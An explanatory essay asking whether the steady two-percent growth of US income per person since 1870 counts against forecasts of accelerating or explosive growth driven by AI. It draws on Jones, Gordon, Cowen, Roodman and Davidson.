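# Steady growth at the economic frontier since 1870 as evidence against accelerating growth

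## What does the record of growth since 1870 show?

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year, on average, since 1870. The average rate hardly changed as Americans adopted electric light, the car, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. The Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from this record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) when he asks how artificial intelligence might affect growth. After reviewing the great inventions of the period, he writes that "apparently none of these innovations changed the long-run growth rate" (reprinted by the economics blog Conversable Economist in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026).

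Over thousands of years, by contrast, world output is nearly flat for most of history and then rises steeply, a shape people call the hockey stick. The percentage rate of growth climbs too. Some forecasters extend that climb and expect growth to become many times faster this century, usually because of AI. Sceptics reply that electricity and computing left US growth at 2 percent, and that AI may well do the same. Jones accepts the steady 2 percent and still thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed growth up. The two camps mostly agree on the numbers but disagree about which period of history is the better guide. The sceptics' case depends in large part on how steady US growth has really been.

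### What the 2 percent measures

The line plots gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is a country's yearly output, adjusted for inflation, divided by its population. The notes to the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United States* define output as the value added by all producers resident in the country, plus taxes on products and minus subsidies.

Growth at a constant percentage rate is exponential. Two percent of $3,000 is $60 and 2 percent of $50,000 is $1,000, so exponential growth gets steeper on an ordinary graph. Economists therefore plot income on a ratio (logarithmic) scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, whether from $4,000 to $8,000 or from $32,000 to $64,000. On this scale, growth at 2 percent, which doubles income about every 35 years, is a straight line. Accelerating growth, where the percentage rate itself rises, still bends upward.

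*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2016) uses the United States to represent the "frontier", meaning the richest countries of a given period. A poorer country can grow quickly by adopting machines and methods that already exist elsewhere, but a frontier country mostly has to wait for someone to invent new ones. Frontier growth therefore better measures how fast new technology raises income.

In Jones's data, American GDP per person rises from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is nearly a seventeenfold increase over 144 years, equivalent to constant growth of just under 2 percent a year. At 1 percent a year, income would have reached only about $12,600 by 2014, and at 3 percent it would have passed $210,000.

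### How steady the line is

Jones also breaks the average into shorter periods:

| Period | Growth of US GDP per person (percent a year) |
|---|---|
| 1870–2007 | 2.03 |
| 1870–1929 | 1.76 |
| 1929–2007 | 2.23 |
| 1900–1950 | 2.06 |
| 1950–2007 | 2.16 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.50 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.82 |
| 1995–2001 | 2.55 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.72 |

Every span of fifty years or more in the table has a growth rate between 1.76 and 2.23 percent. Shorter spans vary more. Growth was fast in the quarter-century after 1950, then came the productivity slowdown of the 1970s and 1980s. GDP per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but this had little lasting effect, and by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak.

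The years since 2014 have not changed this pattern much. In the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) series *Real gross domestic product per capita*, GDP per person fell 2.6 percent in 2020, rose 5.8 percent in 2021, and grew 1.9, 2.0 and 1.9 percent in the next three years, which averages about 1.8 percent a year from 2019 to 2024. World Bank figures show growth of roughly 1.6 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP per person was 1.8 percent higher than a year before, according to the BEA. That is slightly below the long-run average, and no acceleration is visible so far.

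Jones had already tested this steadiness more formally in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). He imagined an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of American GDP per person from 1880 to 1929 and extends it to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5 percent, after 58 years that included the Depression and a world war. It is slightly too high because growth in his data averaged 1.81 percent before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards. In statistical tests, he found no upward trend or lasting shift in the growth rate.

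This is a striking result, but I would not lean on the 5 percent.

Growth varies so much from year to year that even a century of data gives only a rough estimate of the underlying rate. Jones's best estimate is that the underlying rate rose by 0.1 percentage points between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.69 points to a rise of 1.88. The top of that range would mean that the underlying rate had doubled but chance fluctuations had hidden the increase.

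The data have also changed since Jones's 1995 article, which rests on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones used a later edition of Maddison's figures, got 1.75 percent for 1870–1929 and 1.95 percent for 1950–1994, and called the constant trend "only an approximation". His 2016 chapter, which uses official American statistics from 1929 on, gives 2.23 percent for 1929–2007, where the 1995 article gave 1.75 percent for 1929–1987. The twenty extra years cannot explain the gap, because growth would have had to exceed 3.5 percent a year from 1987 to 2007, and it was far lower. On the newer figures, an economist who carried 1.76 percent forward from 1929 would have ended up about 30 percent too low in 2007. That is still respectable for a 78-year forecast, but the error is now in the direction of faster growth.

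### Before 1870

The straight line cannot extend very far back. At 2 percent a year, an income of $3,000 in 1870 implies about $100 in 1700, which is too little to live on, so growth must have been much slower at some earlier time. Jones's 2016 chapter gives figures for "the West" (Western Europe and the United States). The last column here adds his two growth rates to approximate the growth of total output.

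| Year | GDP per person (1990 dollars) | Growth per person since previous date (percent a year) | Population growth (percent a year) | Growth of total output (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | – | – | – |
| 1000 | 420 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| 1500 | 780 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 1820 | 1,240 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1900 | 3,350 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 2.25 |
| 2006 | 26,200 | 1.94 | 0.76 | 2.70 |

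A few pages after the chart that the sceptics use, Jones concludes that growth at the frontier has accelerated over the very long run. He calls the modern stability "misleading as a guide to growth further back in history". Most of the increase in income growth comes in one step, after 1820. Five growth rates are too few to tell whether that step is part of a smooth acceleration or a single change from one regime to another. The models fitted to the hockey stick address that question.

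### Why the world and the frontier can differ

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) compares US GDP per person since 1820 with world output per person since 1500. The US series is close to a straight line on a ratio scale, while the world series bends upward. The bend is gradual because countries began industrial growth at different times.

Suppose the world consists of two countries with equal output and steady populations. One grows at 2 percent a year and the other does not grow, so the world grows at 1 percent. When the second country industrialises and also reaches 2 percent, world growth doubles, although neither country has grown faster than 2 percent. If the second country instead catches up at 5 percent for a while, the world grows at 3.5 percent. World growth can accelerate like this for a long time with no change in growth at the frontier, but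 only until the poorer countries have caught up.

Gross world product, the total output of all countries, also rises with population. Forecasts from the hockey stick often use this total, while the 2 percent record is for output per person. In the table above, growth in output per person rose by 0.70 percentage points between the last two periods, but growth in total output rose by only 0.45 points because population growth fell.

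Growth still accelerated over the longer run, as the hockey stick graph shows. Income per person in the West grew 0.15 percent a year before 1820 and nearly 2 percent a year in the twentieth century, and the West contained the frontier for much of that time. Trammell and Korinek do not regard either graph as a reliable guide to the coming decades. They argue that near-constant growth is "not a fact of nature" but a pattern that has held for particular countries over a particular period.

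### Other starting dates and other countries

Starting in 1870 makes growth look slightly steadier than it was. Calculations on the blog Nintil, using Maddison's data, put average American growth at 1.95 percent a year from 1870 but 1.76 percent from 1800, which implies only about 1.4 percent between 1800 and 1870. Jones's figures imply about 1.7 percent for 1870–1900, followed by 2.06 percent for 1900–1950 and 2.16 percent for 1950–2007. The two sets of data are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that the growth rate rose slowly over two centuries.

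Economists have long disagreed about whether to call this a trend. In *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, Ben-David and Papell (1994) recount that Paul Romer used 40-year averages and found American growth rising between 1840 and 1978, while Moses Abramovitz used moving averages and found it slowing between 1870 and 1953. The size of the increase after 1929 also depends on the dates compared. Splitting Jones's series at 1929 gives a rise of 0.47 points, while comparing 1900–1950 with 1950–2007 gives a rise of 0.10. Jones warns against concluding that growth is speeding up, because the period after 1950 is so mixed.

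The choice of country makes a bigger difference. Ben-David and Papell used data up to 1989 to find the year in which each of 16 countries' trends most clearly broke. In 15 of the 16, income per person grew faster after the break. British growth went from 1.07 to 1.93 percent a year after 1918, French growth from 1.18 to 3.73 percent after 1939, and American growth from 1.67 to 2.09 percent after 1929. Only the United States and Canada returned closely to their old paths. Papell and Prodan (2014), in *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth*, found much the same with over 139 years of data. A single straight trend fits the United States and Canada, while growth rates shifted in seven other rich countries and four Asian ones.

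Jones's 1995 article reports upward shifts in six countries, including Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and he suggests that rebuilding after the war explains them. Ben-David and Papell object that growth usually stayed high even after a country had passed its old path. This is a fair objection to rebuilding as the full explanation, but these countries could also have been catching up with the United States. France could pass its pre-war path and still have plenty of American technology left to adopt, so the French and Japanese accelerations provide little evidence about growth at the frontier.

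Britain is harder to set aside because it was still at or near the frontier in 1870. Its growth of about 1 percent before the First World War was therefore a frontier rate, and some of America's early growth was catching up. A series that followed Britain first and the United States later would show frontier growth roughly doubling between the late nineteenth century and the twentieth. Ben-David and Papell report a similar finding by Romer, that growth in the countries that led in productivity has risen since 1700.

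A ratio scale makes such changes in the growth rate easy to miss. Nintil drew an artificial series with noise, several temporary surges and a growth rate that rises by a tenth in 1950. An exponential curve still fitted it well. The difference between 1.76 and 2.23 percent is also hard to see on Jones's chart, though after 78 years the higher rate leaves income more than 40 percent higher than the lower rate would.

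Some economists doubt that the underlying process is exponential. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Growth in this productivity is the part of output growth that more capital, more hours and better-educated workers do not account for. He also found that the size of the yearly step changed in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Callum Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon, in *Is Growth Additive?*, also found strong evidence for constant steps in the United States. A constant step is a shrinking percentage, since one unit a year is 2 percent of 50 but 1 percent of 100. Capital accumulation can keep income per person growing at the same rate for longer, but on this account that rate would also eventually fall unless the step grew again, as it did around 1930.

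## Has growth at the frontier been slowing down? Gordon and Cowen

The economists Robert Gordon and Tyler Cowen argue that growth in the United States slowed around 1970 and has mostly stayed slow. The slowdown is hard to see in GDP per person but much clearer in labour productivity, which is output per hour of work.

### Productivity beneath the steady line

Output per hour can rise because people work with more machines and buildings, or because they have more schooling and experience. The rest of the growth comes from total factor productivity, which covers everything from new inventions to better management. It also includes any errors in measuring the other contributions, so it was fair of Moses Abramovitz to call it a "measure of our ignorance".

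Jones divides up output per hour like this:

Y/L = (K/Y)^(α/(1−α)) × (H/L) × Z

Y is output, L is hours worked, K is physical capital, H is labour adjusted for skill and Z is total factor productivity. The exponent depends on α, capital's share of income. That share is about a third, which makes the exponent about a half. Since the terms multiply, their growth rates add up, with growth in K/Y counting for about half. Jones compares capital with output, and not with hours, because better technology also leads firms to install more machines, and he wants to credit that investment to the technology. His results for American private business, in percent a year, are:

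| Period | From total factor productivity | From skills and make-up of the workforce | From capital relative to output | Total growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 3.2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.3 |
| 1973–1990 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1990–1995 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1995–2000 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

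Productivity growth halved after 1973, recovered during the dot-com boom and then slowed again. Total factor productivity accounts for the whole drop after 1973, and Jones writes that nobody has convincingly explained the slowdown.

GDP per person slowed much less, by about 0.7 percentage points against 1.7 for output per hour. This is partly because Jones's productivity figures leave out government, and partly because people worked more. GDP per person equals output per hour times hours worked per person, and hours per person rose in the 1970s and 1980s as women moved into paid work and the large baby-boom generation reached working age. The line after 1973 is therefore straight partly because a bigger share of Americans had jobs, and that share cannot keep rising.

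### Gordon's one great wave

*Off Its Pinnacle* (Gordon 2016) summarises Gordon's 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*. The book's starting point is that growth is not steady, because some inventions matter more than others. There was hardly any growth before 1770. *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon 2018) cites an estimate that British income per person grew by 0.2 percent a year between 1270 and 1700.

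Gordon counts three industrial revolutions since then. Steam engines, railways and mechanised cotton spinning arrived between 1770 and 1830. A far more important set of inventions followed between 1870 and 1940, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, but also the telephone, chemicals, antibiotics and modern medicine. The digital revolution began around 1960. In his view it has transformed entertainment, communication and how we handle information, but done much less for food, clothing, housing, transport or health.

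Many of the gains of the century after 1870 could happen only once. In 1890, 22 percent of American infants died, and after 1950 fewer than 1 percent did, so no later medical advance can save another 21 infants in every hundred. Similarly, a household can gain running water, electric light and an indoor bathroom only once.

Output per hour grew 2.82 percent a year between 1920 and 1970, more than a percentage point faster than in 1890–1920 or 1970–2014. Education and extra capital contributed about the same in all three periods, so Gordon attributes the whole difference to innovation. Total factor productivity grew almost three times as fast in 1920–1970 as in the other two periods. Gordon calls this pattern "One Big Wave" in the NBER Reporter (2015).

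Gordon argues that the revival in productivity growth from 1994 to 2004 was another one-time gain. Offices replaced paper, filing cabinets and typewriters with networked computers, and shops installed bar-code scanners. Most of this change was complete by about 2005, and working methods have changed little since. Productivity grew only 0.5 percent a year over the six years to 2015.

Gordon also describes several "headwinds" that would slow income growth even if innovation continued at the same pace: education levels are rising more slowly than before, baby boomers are retiring, inequality is growing and the government has debts to service. In his forecast for 2015–2040, he subtracts the effects of these headwinds one at a time.

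| Step | Percent a year, 2015–2040 | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output per hour in 1970–94 and 2004–15 | 1.38 | |
| Slower gains in education | −0.18 | |
| Output per hour | 1.20 | 2.26 |
| Mainly retirement of the baby boomers | −0.40 | |
| Output per person | 0.80 | 2.11 |
| Rising inequality | −0.40 | |
| Benefit cuts or higher taxes | −0.10 | |
| Median disposable income per person | 0.30 | 1.69 |

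The 0.80 percent figure for output per person is the one to compare with the 2 percent record. Inequality and taxes affect who receives the income, and Gordon deducts them only to get the median American's income. In an earlier chapter, *The Future of Economic Growth* (2015), he warned that young Americans would struggle to match their parents' standard of living.

Gordon's starting figure of 1.38 percent leaves out 1994–2004, when output per hour grew 2.26 percent a year, because he thinks such a decade is unlikely to come again. Including that decade would raise his productivity forecast from 1.20 to about 1.4 percent. That would still be a marked slowdown, but the forecast assumes that no new technology will raise productivity growth as the internet did.

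### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Cowen's book *The Great Stagnation* (2011) also treats fast growth as a passing phase. He argues that Americans had picked the "low-hanging fruit". In a review for the Cato Institute, the economist David Henderson lists three kinds: free land, technological breakthroughs, and clever but uneducated children. Schooling is the easiest to quantify. According to Cowen's figures, cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Stagnation or solution?*, 6 percent of American teenagers finished high school in 1900, and nearly 80 percent did by the time of the book. A country can make that jump only once, and the teenagers who still drop out may be the hardest to help. The case for land looks weaker, and Henderson complains that Cowen presents no data on it.

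Cowen relies on median family income, the income of the family in the middle, as evidence that growth has slowed. He calculates that it would have passed $90,000 by the time he wrote if it had kept growing at its earlier post-war rate. Henderson reasonably objects that GDP per person kept growing at a healthy rate after 1973, so a shortage of new inventions cannot be the whole reason the median family fell behind. Rising inequality would hold back the median without slowing the economy.

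Cowen replied that his critics preferred to attack the income figures and avoid total factor productivity, which also suggests stagnation. Articles of Economics (2012) reproduces the exchange and agrees that total factor productivity did well from 1948 to 1973 and then stalled until about 1995. Jones's table shows the same pattern, but it also shows total factor productivity growing by more than 2 percent a year from 1995 to 2007, which is hard to describe as stagnation.

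The policy writer Brink Lindsey questioned the comparison. In figures that Econlib (2011) quotes, American GDP per person grew 1.9 percent a year in 1973–2007, against 1.3 percent in 1820–1870, 1.8 percent in 1870–1913 and 1.6 percent in 1913–1950. Growth after 1973 was slow only compared with the quarter-century before it, and was somewhat faster than in the three earlier periods.

Cowen predicted that the stagnation would end within twenty years, by about 2031. In *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he recalled arguing in the book that the next big thing, the internet, had already arrived, and that growth would recover once institutions reorganised around it.

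### An average and not a law

In Gordon's figures, electricity and the internal combustion engine raised productivity growth by more than a percentage point for fifty years. This is evidence against sceptics who treat 2 percent as a rate that no invention can shift. Growth in GDP per person stayed closer to 2 percent partly because Americans shortened their working week while productivity was growing fast, and more of them took jobs when it was growing slowly.

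If that is right, 2 percent is an average of a wave of fast growth and the slower periods before and after it, and there is no particular reason to expect growth to return to that rate. It could settle well below 2 percent, as Gordon expects, or rise again if AI proves as useful as electricity.

But the wave gives little support to forecasts of ever faster growth. Even at its height, when electricity, cars and modern medicine were spreading through the country, productivity grew by less than 3 percent a year. Another wave of that size would add about a percentage point to annual growth. Gordon and Cowen also put the best years several decades in the past, so on either account growth was not accelerating when they wrote.

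### Do the statistics miss digital gains?

The main objection to both books is that GDP leaves out much of what digital technology provides. People pay nothing for web searches, online maps or Wikipedia, so these add little to measured output however useful they are. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee make this argument in "Computing Bounty", a chapter in Lindsey's edited volume on the growth slowdown. Cowen accepts some of it. In remarks quoted in Wei's *Glass half full?*, he gives the example of music, where record companies earn less but listeners are better off.

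Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown, though, only if the statistics miss more than they used to. Gordon argues that they missed more before 1970. GDP did not capture the value of clean running water or lower infant mortality, and the consumer price index left out cars until 1936. Correcting for such omissions raises mid-century growth and makes the later slowdown larger. The dates are also a problem for the objection, because productivity growth slowed in the 1970s and Google was not founded until 1998.

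Free digital services could still explain the second slowdown, after 2004, but they would have to be worth a great deal. Chad Syverson, an economist at the University of Chicago, writes for the Economic Innovation Group that output per hour grew nearly 3 percent a year in 1995–2004 and about 1.5 percent in the 2010s. After ten years at the slower rate, business output is about 14 percent lower than it would have been at the faster rate. Business produces roughly three-quarters of GDP, so in 2014 the shortfall was about $6,000 per American, or $24,000 for a family of four. That is several times what such a family would have spent on phones, computers and internet access. People can value a service at far more than they pay for it, but the same was true of electric light and antibiotics.

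AI has revived the dispute in two forms. Syverson describes a "productivity J-curve", in which firms that adopt a new technology first spend heavily on training and reorganisation. Accountants record this spending as a cost, although it builds lasting assets. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, when firms use the assets that the statistics never counted. Syverson, Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the first phase could last well over a decade for earlier technologies. On this view, weak productivity figures in the early years of AI would be little evidence that AI is failing to raise productivity.

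The other argument concerns AI output itself. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, whose results Cowen posted in *AI in gdp* (2026), estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion in 2025, under 1 percent of GDP. They estimate that its quality-adjusted output is growing by more than 2,000 percent a year. How much growth the official figures miss depends on whether a model that is twenty times better by some technical measure gives its users close to twenty times the benefit.

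### Productivity since 2015

Gordon's forecast can now be checked against more than ten years of data. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in nonfarm business grew 1.5 percent a year from late 2007 to late 2019, and 2.2 percent a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. Annual growth was 2.0 percent in 2023, 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier.

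These numbers cover only nonfarm business, about 76 percent of GDP, while Gordon's 1.20 percent covers the whole economy, so the two are not directly comparable. But even if productivity in the rest of the economy had not grown, the rate for the whole economy since 2019 would be about 1.7 percent, still well above his forecast.

GDP per person gives a cleaner comparison, and by that measure Gordon's forecast looks too low. He forecast growth of 0.80 percent a year from 2015 to 2040, or 22 percent in total. GDP per person rose about 11 percent between 2019 and 2025 alone, so for the forecast to hold, it could rise only about 10 percent over the other nineteen years combined.

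This recovery doesn't show that growth is accelerating. The 2.2 percent rate since 2019 equals the average since 1947 and is below the rate during the boom of 1995–2004. Some economists doubt that even this recovery is real. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of running people and machines harder when demand is strong. By that measure, productivity rose just 0.2 percent over the year. Matthew Klein, in his newsletter The Overshoot, calculated that output per hour in the second quarter of 2026 was about 2 percent higher than in 2025, a growth rate only slightly above the 2004–2019 trend. Both wrote before September's revisions, which raised growth by 0.2 percentage points in both 2024 and 2025. Early estimates can also be too high. Brynjolfsson's early estimate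 for 2025, which Cowen quoted in *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* (2026), was 2.7 percent, and the official figure is now 2.3 percent.

AI has probably contributed little to the recovery so far. Syverson notes that productivity picked up in mid-2022, when investment in AI was still minor. Productivity has since improved somewhat more in industries that use more AI, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), reports an estimate by Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economist, that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Productivity rose by about 14 percent over the same period. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that he found no gain in total factor productivity behind the growth of 2024 and 2025.

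Forecasters have nonetheless become more optimistic. According to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026), the median ten-year forecast for productivity growth in a regular survey of professionals rose from 1.3 percent in 2023, close to Gordon's number, to 1.8 percent in early 2026. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* expresses some alarm that in February the Congressional Budget Office included a gain from AI in its projections for the first time.

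### Gordon and Cowen on AI

Gordon's forecast of 1.20 percent growth already accounts for AI. In 2016 he listed "robotics, artificial intelligence and big data" among the innovations that would produce that growth, along with 3-D printing and driverless vehicles. Writing six years before ChatGPT, he saw AI as a continuation of the digital revolution.

Cowen is slightly more optimistic. In *The economic impact of AI* (2023), he guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American growth. He reasons partly from the Industrial Revolution. British growth was about 0.6 percent a year in 1760–1780 and reached only about 2.4 percent in its best decades, because each advance had to wait for others, as steel mills did for railways and railways did for an agreed gauge.

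He also notes that the development of Korea, China and India brought a vast number of educated people into the world economy, yet American growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been recently. If so much extra human intelligence did not raise growth at the frontier, he asks why artificial intelligence should raise it by much. One possible answer is that growth would have fallen further without those people, because new ideas were becoming harder to find.

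His estimate has barely changed since, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. He repeated the half-point estimate in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, where he called it "very much a guess" and said it was not based on pessimism about the models. In a January 2026 interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he explained that about half the economy, including government, health care and higher education, resists change. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes a keynote in which he predicted that AI would raise growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5.

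Cowen calculates that with that extra half-point of growth, an income of $80,000 would reach almost $275,000 after fifty years instead of almost $215,000. But yearly growth varies so much that it could take many decades to tell from GDP figures alone whether he was right.

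## How strongly does the record count against extending the hockey stick?

Explosive growth, meaning growth of gross world product above 30 percent a year, would double the world economy in under three years. Some forecasters think it could arrive this century, because growth has sped up so much over the last ten thousand years. The sceptical argument against them has three premises:

1. If growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger, growth rates should have kept rising.
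2. At the frontier they have hardly risen for over a century, though incomes have multiplied many times.
3. World output cannot accelerate for long unless the frontier does, because poorer countries eventually run out of technology to copy.

Sceptics conclude that the acceleration has ended and that nobody should extend the hockey stick. The writer Magnus Vinding makes a similar case from world output, which has doubled about three times since 1960. Before then, by his estimate, three doublings had always brought faster growth, but this time growth fell from over 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s.

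The premises hold up fairly well. Faster population growth could also make world output accelerate, but population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. The second premise is safer for data starting in 1900 than in 1870, because Britain grew slowly in the late nineteenth century. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found clear acceleration in data for the United States, England and France starting in 1700 or 1800, but very little in data starting around 1900. The conclusion is weaker than the premises, because growth that has stopped accelerating could start accelerating again.

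### Roodman's curve

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), produced the most careful version of the rival forecast. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a curve to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Leaving out some details, the curve is:

growth rate = s × Y^B

Suppose output grows at the rate sY^B, where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is positive, growth gets faster as output rises. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) gives a preferred estimate of 0.552 for B. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.552, or about 1.47.

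The full model adds a small rate of depreciation and random shocks, which represent events like plagues and lucky inventions. The shocks let Roodman simulate thousands of alternative histories and see where the real one falls among them.

Without the shocks and the depreciation, 1 divided by the growth rate falls by B, or 0.552, every year. At 7 percent growth it starts at about 14.3 and reaches zero in 26 years, when growth and output become infinite. Roodman's median year for this is 2047. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model must break down at some point, perhaps after output has become enormous. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of explosive growth and got a median of 2043, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065.

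The curve predicts much faster growth at the frontier than has occurred. In it, the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power 0.552. American income per person has risen almost seventeenfold since 1870, and 17^0.552 is about 4.8, so an economy that grew at 2 percent in 1870 should now be growing at about 9.5 percent. This applies the exponent loosely, because it was estimated from total world output, not income per person. But when Roodman fitted French income per person, as a stand-in for the frontier, the exponent was 0.945, which implies American growth of about 29 percent today.

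American growth rose slightly after 1929, but by much less than the curve implies. On Jones's later figures, growth was about a quarter faster in 1929–2007 than in 1870–1929. Income roughly quadrupled between the middle of the earlier period and the middle of the later one, so with an exponent of 0.552 the growth rate should have more than doubled.

### How far off is it?

For the world as a whole, Davidson reports that the median prediction for growth in 2020 was 7 percent, when actual growth had been running at about 3 percent. He also reports that, compared with simulations based on earlier data, actual output was between the 40th and 50th percentiles in 1980 and between the 20th and 30th in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019. At least 70 percent of the simulations had higher output in each of those four later years.

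Davidson calls these results surprising but not hugely so. That is fair for any one of them, because the model allows for large shocks and a single slow decade hardly contradicts it. Four in a row are harder to dismiss. If the model were right, the percentiles should be independent, and the chance of four particular results all landing below the 30th would be 0.3^4, or less than 1 percent. That figure exaggerates how unlikely the run is, because the run was picked out after the results were known. Davidson also points out that the run would be less surprising under a model in which good and bad spells persist. Still, something other than bad luck is probably holding growth down.

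The French figures look worse, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because the model fitted French incomes poorly from the start. Every figure after 1870 is below the median, and most are between the 20th and 35th percentiles. However, in at least half of the simulations that begin in 10,000 BCE, simulated French income is already infinite by 6600 BCE. Roodman had also warned that the model suits total output better than output per person.

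Davidson also makes a simpler comparison, between the recent lack of acceleration and earlier pauses in world growth:

| Period without acceleration | Length in years | Output multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| World, 200 BCE–1000 CE | 1,200 | 1.7 |
| World, 1200–1400 | 200 | 1.0 |
| World, 1970–2020 | 50 | 5.4 |
| Frontier, since about 1900 | 120 | 10 to 15 |

The last row is rough because it uses both total English output and American income per person. Even so, the frontier has gone more than twice as long as the world without accelerating, and has grown two or three times as much in that time. The older pauses lasted longer than the world's recent one but involved very little growth. This matters because the growth rate in Roodman's model depends on the size of the economy. World output rose 5.4-fold after 1970, which should have made growth about two and a half times faster, but growth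 fell.

One repair is to start the forecast from the world's actual growth rate. Davidson built a variant that does this, and its median year for explosive growth is 2082. The simple rule above gives a similar date, with growth rising from 3 percent in 2020 to 30 percent about 54 years later, in the mid-2070s. So most of the delay comes from correcting the starting point. Giving less weight to older data moves the median to about 2090.

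The variant's 80 percent range runs from 2035 to 2870, so the historical data alone barely constrain the timing. The variant also assumes that growth will now start rising again, after decades in which it hasn't. Anyone convinced by the sceptical argument will reject that assumption.

### The view from 1750

Some sceptics make the cruder point that annual growth of 30 percent is far outside anything people have seen. Even China averaged under 10 percent during its rapid catch-up. Davidson thinks the economist Bryan Caplan gives explosive growth a tiny probability for roughly this reason.

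Davidson answers that the same reasoning would have failed before. In 1750, world growth had never exceeded about 0.3 percent a year, so someone reasoning this way would have ruled out 3 percent, which the world reached shortly after 1900. Someone in 5000 BCE, when the highest rate so far was about 0.03 percent, would likewise have ruled out 0.3 percent.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks explosive growth is impossible because it is unprecedented, but a weaker reason to expect it by 2100. The person in 1750 was wrong about the next 150 years but would have been right about the next 80. Davidson accepts that a tenfold rise in the growth rate by 2100 would be faster than any before it. He replies that these rises have been getting faster, since the one from 0.03 to 0.3 percent took about 6,000 years and the one from 0.3 to 3 percent took a few hundred. But that reply assumes the pattern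 of acceleration still holds, and the sceptic's case is that it stopped around 1900.

Most economists seem to side with the sceptics. In the survey that Davidson found most useful, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth in income per person would average below 5 percent a year to 2100. However, the survey gave them growth rates only for 1900–2000 and did not mention advanced AI, so their answers may mostly repeat the record in dispute.

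### Did falling birth rates end the acceleration?

A better way to answer the sceptic is to accept that growth stopped accelerating and explain why. The explanation starts with the fact that any number of factories can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of machines or other inputs. Doubling an economy's workers, machines and skills can double its output, and doubling its technology as well quadruples it.

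Roodman gives an example that begins with one unit of each input and one unit of output. Over a generation people invest enough to double every input, so output rises to 4. They can now invest four times as much, which adds 4 units to each input, for a total of 6. Output is then 6 × 6 = 36, so it grew fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

The loop only works like this if more output leads to more people. For most of history it did, because food limited the population. More people had more ideas, which raised output further. But from about 1880, families in rich countries had fewer children as they got richer (the demographic transition). Extra output then made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. Davidson finds that, with realistic numbers, the feedback from capital and technology alone is too weak to make growth accelerate.

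On this account, growth should have accelerated until the late nineteenth century and then stopped accelerating, which is roughly what happened at the frontier. The steady record would then be no evidence against the theory behind the hockey stick, because the theory predicts steady growth while investment cannot expand the workforce. AI that could do people's jobs would remove that limit, because companies could build more workers the way they now build more machines. Davidson argues that growth would then probably accelerate again, unless ideas become too hard to find or a few tasks prove hard to automate.

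Davidson cites some independent evidence that population drove technology in the past. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from each other since about 10,000 BCE: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. Their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by initial population. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so the match is unlikely to be chance. But other differences between the regions could explain it. Eurasia, for example, seems to have begun with better plants and animals to domesticate.

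A forecast from 1960 also shows how suddenly the loop can break. Roodman describes how the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to two thousand years of world population. They announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked only eight years later. No one could have told from the curve's good fit to past data that families were about to change their behaviour.

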